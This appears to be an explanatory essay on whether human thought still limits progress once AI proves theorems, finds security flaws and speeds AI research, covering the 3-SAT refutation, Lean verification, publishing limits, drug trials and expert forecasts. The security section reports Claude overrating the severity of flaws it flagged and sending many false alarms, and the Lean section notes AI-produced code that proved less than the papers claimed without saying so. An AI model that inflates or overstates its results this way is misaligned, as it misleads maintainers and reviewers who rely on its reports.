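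Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. It held that for some fixed number c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least this much time:

time = 2^(c × n)

If c were 0.1, the minimum time would double with every ten extra variables, whatever the method. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard too. It implied, for instance, that nobody could find a group of k mutual friends in a large network much faster than by checking every group of k people.

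In late October, OpenAI released an algorithm, found by its AI, that solves 3-SAT in roughly this time:

time = 2^(n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

The fraction log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false. But it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors left out, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every combination. It falls to one half only when the number of variables has 78 digits. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use in practice.

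Anthropic then published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The company reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input on October 16, before OpenAI's release. OpenAI also credited its algorithm to AI and supplied a machine-checked proof. People had posed the question 27 years earlier.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest possible algorithm. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who wrote both blog posts about the refutation, recommends starting with O'Donnell's. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof. The work of these researchers helped more people understand why the hypothesis is false.

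The conclusions researchers drew from the refuted hypothesis may still be true, but they now need other support. The algorithm doesn't speed up every hard problem. Translating the traveling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for example, adds so many variables that the advantage disappears.

### What still waits on people

Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's work, and AI has taken over the parts to very different degrees.

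| Work | Who does it in late 2026 | What waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Proving | AI, people, and the two together | Perhaps some problems that AI can't yet solve |
| Checking | Software checks the steps; people check what the theorem says | Reading the definitions |
| Understanding | People, often with AI's help | Most of the October proofs |
| Choosing problems | Mostly people | A supply of good new questions |
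| Building theories | Mostly people | Concepts that other mathematicians can use |

For problems that AI can solve, human thought is helpful but no longer needed to find a proof. People can still extend AI's results. One week after OpenAI's unit distance result, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

More human thought might also help with problems that AI can't solve. The October model solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it received, as Fortnow (2026) pointed out in *Open No More*. Fortnow believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. But in 2022 Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of an informal proof, and now admits failing to imagine that it would soon find the proofs too.

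### Checking proofs by computer

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. About 45 percent of the October papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

A computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless programmer might write "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the statement as grammatical, but would reject any proof of it.

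For about 38 of the 290 October theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it would. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves only one of the paper's corollaries. As of mid-November, no one had systematically compared the statements in the code with the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect problems.

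Human checkers have far less to read than the computer does. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but the definitions a person would need to check take up only about 5,600 of them, or roughly 2 percent. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a theorem with a wrong definition would probably be impossible to prove.

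Some of the remaining work needs computers more than thought. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, but Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. The company had to lend him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

AI has also made it easier to write proofs in Lean. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains why it is surprisingly hard to write Lean proofs of steps that any expert would consider obvious, such as showing that a computer can do a simple calculation quickly. OpenAI had left one important October result without Lean code, but it posted a Lean proof after Fortnow had drafted the explanation. Fortnow then added a note suggesting that readers might ignore the whole post. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician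 with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

Formalizing all of mathematics would take more judgment. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support the idea in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a badly coordinated effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. People are still needed to check definitions and organize the shared library, but a few careful experts may be enough for a very large number of proofs.

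### Proofs that nobody has understood

The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had not yet understood almost any of the proofs. The release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on a standard method of approximation is very hard for many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent many years trying to prove the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI's help. It used a strange new code with a recursive construction and cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. Moshkovitz asked another AI model to state one of the proof's main components properly, and the model did so by combining claims from throughout the paper.

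Poor writing was already a problem before October. Quanta Magazine describes a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, that settles a question about the geometry of a six-dimensional sphere. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written".

A reader can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student verifying each step of a difficult manuscript. When Fortnow's adviser, Michael Sipser, then asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow had nothing to say. Fortnow understood the result only years later, after writing a different proof of it with a colleague. A Lean certificate similarly assures mathematicians that a proof is correct without giving them the intuition behind it.

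AI can shorten the work of writing up and understanding proofs. Fortnow finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, and readers can ask an AI about a confusing step instead of trying to reach the author. However, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a set of predictions that people will read, repair and rewrite the proofs themselves, with repeated warnings that this will take time. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

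### Rationing human attention

Conferences and employers have begun to limit the attention they give to new papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, capped submissions at five per author for 2027 and requires a video in which an author explains the work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* states that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. If each paper needed three reviews, reviewers, who are allowed to use AI, would have to write about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400.

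The preprint server arXiv, where researchers share papers before formal publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers, according to its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The total can still grow under a per-person limit if enough new people submit, and it rose to 42,152 in October, *Times Higher Education* reported.

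Universities face a similar problem when hiring. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes guidelines from a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, perhaps by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

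These rules treat human attention as scarce, much as the approval rule did in the imaginary laboratory. The organizers could let AI read and rank everything, which would probably speed up publication. They have chosen to keep people involved because they want to know what a person understood, and they can no longer infer that from a correct proof under that person's name.

### Choosing problems and building theories

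Terence Tao (2026) worries that mathematicians are using up good open problems faster than they can replace them. People could invent endless new problems, such as finding a distant digit of pi, but the answers to most would teach them nothing. Tao compares this to a country that runs out of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the past six months. At that pace, the other 68 would last about 13 months, though they may well be harder.

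Someone also has to put problems into a usable form. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected problems by Paul Erdős, who sometimes stated them ambiguously, and worked out the most sensible version of each. AI systems and human researchers could then try to solve them. If good problems run short, more of this work would raise output appreciably, and human thought could become the limiting factor again. But AI can already rank existing problems. Leech and colleagues use such a ranking to report that the October release included proofs for 90 of the top 500. The step from ranking problems to proposing them is smaller than Tao's warning might suggest, though nobody yet knows whether the new problems would be worth solving.

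New theories can matter more than the theorems they make possible. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes an unpublished paper whose real innovation was its language, especially two definitions, rather than the theorem it proved. Other mathematicians later used that language in a 700-page book. The October proofs also contain new objects, such as the code in the unique games proof. The abstraction barrier will stay unsettled until it is clear whether these objects become concepts that mathematicians use elsewhere or remain devices for a single proof, which will take time.

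### Whether mathematicians' work is ending or moving

Some mathematicians feel that AI has taken away the part of their work they cared about. Jake Boggan spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, then learned that the October release had solved it. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, Boggan compared the feeling to hearing that a former girlfriend had died suddenly. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) mentions a young researcher who was thinking of leaving the field, and a student who wondered what the point was after ChatGPT immediately solved a step they had been stuck on. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, refuses to use AI.

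djbinder points out that mathematicians are in a worse position than professional Go players, who can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become. Mathematics is cumulative, so a theorem needs to be proved only once. There may be little demand for a slower human proof of something that a machine has already proved.

Buzzard is excited about the future and cites William Thurston, who argued in a 1994 essay that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. Critics say that mathematicians have begun to emphasize this only because machines now prove hard theorems. Buzzard replies that experts have always known that prizewinning results bring new understanding as well as a new theorem. Past prizes don't show which of these mathematicians valued, because whoever proved a hard theorem usually supplied the new ideas too. AI can now produce a theorem without new ideas.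 Scholze gives the example of elliptic curves, a kind of equation that mathematicians grade by a number called the rank. The people who found a curve of rank 29 explained it geometrically, but recent curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations.

Moshkovitz imagines a future that is "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help them check and carry out those ideas. But people would remain important to new results only if their vision added something to what AI could come up with alone. Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that people chose, so it doesn't show whether AI could choose them equally well. If it could, mathematicians with good taste might still love their work without helping to produce theorems any faster.

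They would matter more if the goal were for people to understand mathematics. Human attention would then be the limiting factor by definition:

results understood = min(results proved, results people can absorb)

Suppose the specialists in a field can understand 50 major results a year and machines prove 400. If the machines proved 800, the specialists would still understand only 50. Doubling the number of specialists would raise that to 100, and so would explanations clear enough to halve the time needed to understand each result.

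Aaronson argues that human understanding also has practical value, because mathematicians could use the ideas in the October papers to do new things if they understood them. He adds that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. Machines have started to build on their own results. The October proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, and four other papers cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. AI can therefore prove further theorems before people understand the earlier ones. The sign error that spread through three manuscripts shows the risk of building on unchecked work, but a computer could have caught it without anyone understanding the proof.

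## What research and the economy wait for besides thought

Mathematicians need little besides thought and computers. Biologists also have to wait for cells to grow, drug companies for patients to respond, and AI laboratories for chips. Anyone who claims that human thought will stop being the limiting factor assumes that it is now, which isn't obvious outside mathematics. If a field is already short of something else, even a superintelligence may not speed it up much.

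### Why researchers seem scarce

Economists have long treated researchers as the source of progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which technology improves at this rate:

growth rate of technology = L^λ ÷ A^β

L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both are one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but once technology is twice as good, keeping the same growth rate takes twice as many researchers. With no researchers, progress stops. In this model human thought meets both tests for a limiting factor, partly because the model doesn't include laboratories as an input to research.

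Bloom, Jones and two colleagues tested the idea in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Cunningham and colleagues summarize the evidence as showing that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving steadily. That fits the view that thought is scarce, since these industries kept advancing by adding more of it. But a company that hires more researchers usually buys more equipment for them too, so the history doesn't show what the added researchers would have achieved without the extra equipment.

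*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will soon make research effort grow far faster. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The paper estimates that AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, more than 500 times the human growth rate, because each year the computing capacity available to run AI grows 2.5-fold and each unit of it comes to support ten times as much work of a given quality.

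| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 129 | 28% |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | 733 | 468% |
| 3 | 112 | 15,625 | 15,737 | 2,047% |

By the third year, people would supply less than 1 percent of the effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the underlying trends to slow within a decade, but still think AI will likely bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

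More thought speeds up progress only to the extent that thought is scarce. If progress were the square root of thought times experiments, a hundredfold increase in thought alone would make progress ten times as fast. If thought mattered much less, with an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same speedup would take a 100,000-fold increase. With thought growing 25-fold a year, the speedup would then arrive after about three and a half years instead of one and a half, only two years later. But if every idea needed its own experiment, as in the imaginary laboratory, more thought wouldn't get more ideas tested once all the slots were full. The argument therefore depends less on how important thought is than on whether it can make up for missing experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics.

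### Amodei's other limits

Amodei lists five things that could hold back progress even if machines were far more intelligent than people.

| Limit | Example | How intelligence might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animals grow at a fixed speed, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones | Cell experiments that replace animal experiments |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | Faster construction of a bigger accelerator |
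| Complexity | Nobody can predict the paths of three orbiting bodies far ahead in the general case | Only slightly |
| Laws and habits | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power | Better-run clinical trials |
| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimeter | Not at all |

Amodei thinks more thought would still speed up biology. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria have CRISPR, but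 took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes in general.

Hindsight makes the CRISPR example look stronger than it is. Biologists knew of many other oddities in bacteria, and they would have needed experiments to find out which were useful. Still, if a lack of ideas caused even some of these delays, both a shortage of thought and slow experiments can hold biology back at the same time. Amodei expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very skeptical that it could bring 100 years' worth in one year, because some experiments have to happen in sequence.

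### Why more intelligence has changed little so far

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks machines smarter than people already exist, and asks why the world hasn't changed much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

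One explanation is that people are already close to the best possible performance at many tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, since each improvement matters less once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. In a passage that Smith quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue that in many fields chance makes some errors unavoidable and people already make few others. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

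If they are right about elections, human thought already isn't the limiting factor in forecasting them. A team that has learned all it can from the polls gains nothing from another clever member. But the argument doesn't apply to fields such as mathematics or computer security, where people plainly miss things that a better thinker could find. It also concerns how well one mind can think, and AI can greatly increase the amount of thinking without being wiser than the wisest person. Smith points out that companies can build more data centers whenever they can afford them, whereas nobody knows how to raise the human birth rate much.

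The slow change so far is weak evidence that thought is plentiful. Firms may not yet have reorganized their work around AI, and when Epoch AI tested models on its own jobs, even the best fell short of what it expects of employees. So the economy could still be short of the kind of thought that current AI can't reliably supply.

### Drug trials

Much of the time it takes to develop a drug is spent waiting for results. Suppose a company spends five years finding a drug and preparing it for tests in people, and eight more years on trials and approval. These are round numbers, but the proportions are realistic. If a superintelligence could do all the work of the first five years in an afternoon, the drug would reach patients in eight years instead of thirteen, or about 1.6 times as fast.

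A drug company with no spare capacity for trials wouldn't gain much from having more candidates, but it would gain from having better ones. If it can test 100 candidates and better thinking raises the success rate from the usual 10 percent or so to 20 percent, it gets 20 drugs instead of 10 without running any more trials. A shortage of good thinking can therefore limit drug development even though trials take most of the time, because trials are worth more when researchers choose candidates well.

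Better drugs can also need smaller trials. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a great many patients to detect any benefit. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

patients per group = 16 ÷ (benefit ÷ spread)²

Each group in a trial needs about 400 patients if the benefit is a fifth of the usual spread in patients' results, but only 25 if it is four-fifths. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. Amodei attributes this partly to how well the vaccines worked, although governments were also in an unusual hurry. He thinks two months might have been enough.

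Some trials would still take a long time no matter how good the drug was. A treatment that slows aging may take decades to show its full effect, and doctors can't shorten the wait by recruiting more patients. Unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome, neither people nor machines can get the answer much sooner by thinking harder.

### Security flaws that nobody has fixed

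AI has made security flaws in software much easier to find, but another part of security work remains a bottleneck. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source developers look for flaws with its Mythos model. The company also scans widely used open-source programs and reports flaws to their maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists these totals as of November 2.

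| What happened | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| AI proposed a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched the flaw | 629 |

The rows don't form a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, and some of those may be false alarms. The company's public ledger of individual findings shows fewer fixes. It lists 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers have fixed about 12 percent of the reported flaws by the dashboard's count and about 4 percent by the ledger's.

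The gap between findings and fixes is growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total between early September and early November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down as early as May, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

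False alarms use up some of that human capacity. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had checked 34 by early November. Of those he had checked, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. AI also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

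Human thought is still the limiting factor for these open-source programs, but it is now needed more for judging and repairing flaws than for finding them. Another hundred skilled maintainers could help far more than another 10,000 possible flaws. The ledger makes progress look slower than it is because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, it leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. In an earlier update, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

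Those companies have paid engineers and can approve changes to their own code, which suggests that open-source projects are short of staff as well as skill. Better AI could also relieve the shortage by rejecting its own false alarms and writing patches that maintainers trust. But Anthropic's latest scanning tool still leaves maintainers to sort through the findings.

### Researchers and chips in AI laboratories

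AI laboratories need both researchers to think of experiments and chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If a laboratory divides its budget well, an input's share of spending matches its proportional effect on output, so 1 percent more researchers would produce about a third of a percent more research. If that share stayed the same, doubling the researchers without adding chips would raise output by about 26 percent. That is an appreciable gain, so human thought limits AI research today, though it isn't the only limit.

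In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily chips and researchers can replace each other, using changes in their relative cost. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One reason is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. A large number of AI researchers could make quick progress with the chips a laboratory already has if they can test ideas on small models, but most of them would be waiting for chips if they can trust only tests on very large models.

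An AI laboratory also has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running experiments, so more thinking leaves fewer chips for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues ask, as Tadepalli does, whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, it could if:

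return to research × gain in research effort per point of AI capability × 6.5 > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where a model gains roughly 6.5 points when its algorithms become e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient. They set the return to research at one, so each additional point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

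AI has begun to help researchers decide what to do as well as write code. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, but a summary in METR's *Notes* puts the implied gain in an individual researcher's productivity at only somewhat more than twofold.

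### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has when it guesses the next piece of text, so lower is better. The standard measure of loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for METR. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If these losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

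The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused computing capacity. If that is right, OpenAI already had the ideas and needed a training run that worked, rather than AI researchers to remove a shortage of ideas.

The acceleration also doesn't appear in every measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of AI capability, including Epoch's, show no such break. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems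 and writing code. The figures are good evidence that one part of AI development sped up, but they don't show whether people, AI or chips were responsible.

### Whether better thinking can loosen the other limits

Amodei accepts that other shortages will slow AI at first, but expects AI to find ways around many of them. It could simulate an experiment instead of running it, design one that reveals more, or direct robots that run many at once. How far this has already happened varies widely.

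AlphaFold is the best example of a system whose predictions can replace experiments, but it was trained on a large body of laboratory results, and nobody has comparable records of how untested drugs affect people. Amodei raises the possibility that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, could reduce the need for human trials.

Better use of data has also made up for a shortage of computing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Some of the improvement came from collecting more text, and some from working out how to extract and filter it, which takes thought. The experiment used relatively easy tests and little computing power, so the balance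 could differ in the largest models.

Smith's hopes for manufacturing are more speculative. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimeter high. According to Noahpinion, nobody could write down how Zeiss does this, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks that different employees use, often without noticing. Smith suggests that AI could learn these tricks from cameras and sensors and then propose improvements. A factory would still have to try each improvement, though it might learn more from each trial.

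Smith also thinks AI may be able to use patterns in nature that are too complicated for people to understand, which Smith calls "cloud laws". The main evidence is language, which AI learned to use well even though researchers never found simple rules that explain it. No one knows whether turbulence or the economy has similar patterns. AI had an enormous supply of text to learn from, but measurements of an economy are much harder to collect.

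Robots could run experiments all night and make fewer mistakes, but they can't make cells divide faster. They would help laboratories that are short of staff more than those waiting for something to grow.

If machines find ways around these limits, progress will be faster, but human thought won't necessarily matter more, because the machines would be doing the thinking that shortened the trial or improved the experiment. People would keep setting the pace mainly where someone had to persuade them or wait for their decision. For example, a better chip design won't get a data center built if the neighbors successfully oppose it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

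### Decisions at human speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important decisions to become harder as technology speeds up, because people and institutions can't speed up as much. They imagine the past century's technological changes happening over the same hundred years, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have about a tenth as much time to understand each invention before deciding what to do about it.

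AI advisers could help by explaining the choices and predicting their consequences. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think good decisions would still have to wait for human brains and for institutions with fixed schedules. If history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide in 24 hours.

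## Surveys of expert forecasts and of what people want done by people

Researchers have asked thousands of people when machines will be able to do the thinking that progress now depends on. They have also tested how much people care whether a person did the work, because a preference for human work could keep people in some jobs even after machines do them better.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

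For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| What machines could do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
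|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations are made up of tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

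Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. Respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or they may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Only the group asked about tasks was also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

*High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post by a former employee of AI Impacts, which ran the survey, considers these explanations and finds none fully satisfactory. Its best guess is that people imagine a "task" as narrow and well specified, whereas an occupation also includes vague responsibilities. The examples may have encouraged this, because some respondents had just considered tasks such as folding laundry, while others had considered surgeons and AI researchers. Respondents expected machines to match people in those two occupations later than in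 any of the example tasks.

If that guess is right, then between the two dates machines can do any clearly described job, but people still have to work out what needs doing. Human thought could be the limiting factor throughout that period, though a commenter on the post expects it to be short. A company that automated everyone except its chief executive would have to wait for that person's decisions, and a rival that automated the chief executive too could push it out of the market.

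The wording of the questions also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that people put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away when given a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when given a year and asked for a probability.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The researchers in that survey expected machines to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Anthropic's models proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, after three years. The researchers had expected a machine to be able to wire a new house five years before it could prove publishable theorems. When asked which occupation would be among the last for machines to take over, they most often named one in computing or mathematics.

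More recent forecasts have also quickly become outdated. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. An early success suggests that the experts underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, though it doesn't prove that 60 percent was wrong. The success is much weaker evidence about their forecasts for surgery or wiring houses, where thinking is only part of the job.

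### What forecasters expected in 2026

The same panel answered new questions in April and May 2026, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its members include AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

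- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050.

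A system could meet this definition while people remained essential. It could leave people a tenth of the tasks in every occupation, and in Tadepalli's model, one more human researcher is worth far more when machines can do 90 percent of the tasks than when they can do none. A system that cost five times as much as a person might also replace few people at first.

People who work at AI companies expect faster progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and staff at Anthropic mostly the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. The staff can see unreleased models, but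 they also chose to work at a company that expects AI to be transformative.

A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It also reports that when the researchers entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median projected growth rate for the American economy in 2030 was 5.4 percent for the adults and 17.1 percent for the staff.

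These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. An AI could make a Nobel-level discovery in 2030 while most discoveries still depended on people, or while laboratories had more good ideas than they could test.

### What forecasters think progress would wait for

A few surveys come closer to asking about limiting factors. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most. Halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least, though still substantially. On that view, human thought limited AI research but was not the main limit. The answers are rough, because suspiciously many people said that an input made no difference at all or that it accounted for all the progress.

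The same researchers gave a median 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task, and a median 80 percent chance that it would within thirty years. A long delay would be surprising if a lack of thought were the only thing holding progress back.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI had surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks. In this scenario, AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The median economist forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.5 percent when economists did not assume the scenario. They justified their modest forecasts mainly by pointing to the decades businesses have taken to adopt earlier technologies such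 as electricity. They also mentioned an aging population and shortages of energy, chips and data centers.

Almost none of these obstacles is a shortage of ideas. The economists seem to expect human thought to stop limiting growth in this scenario, except where people are slow to change how they work. Their forecasts are also very uncertain. When Karger and colleagues combined the probabilities from about 60 economists, the result was a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent.

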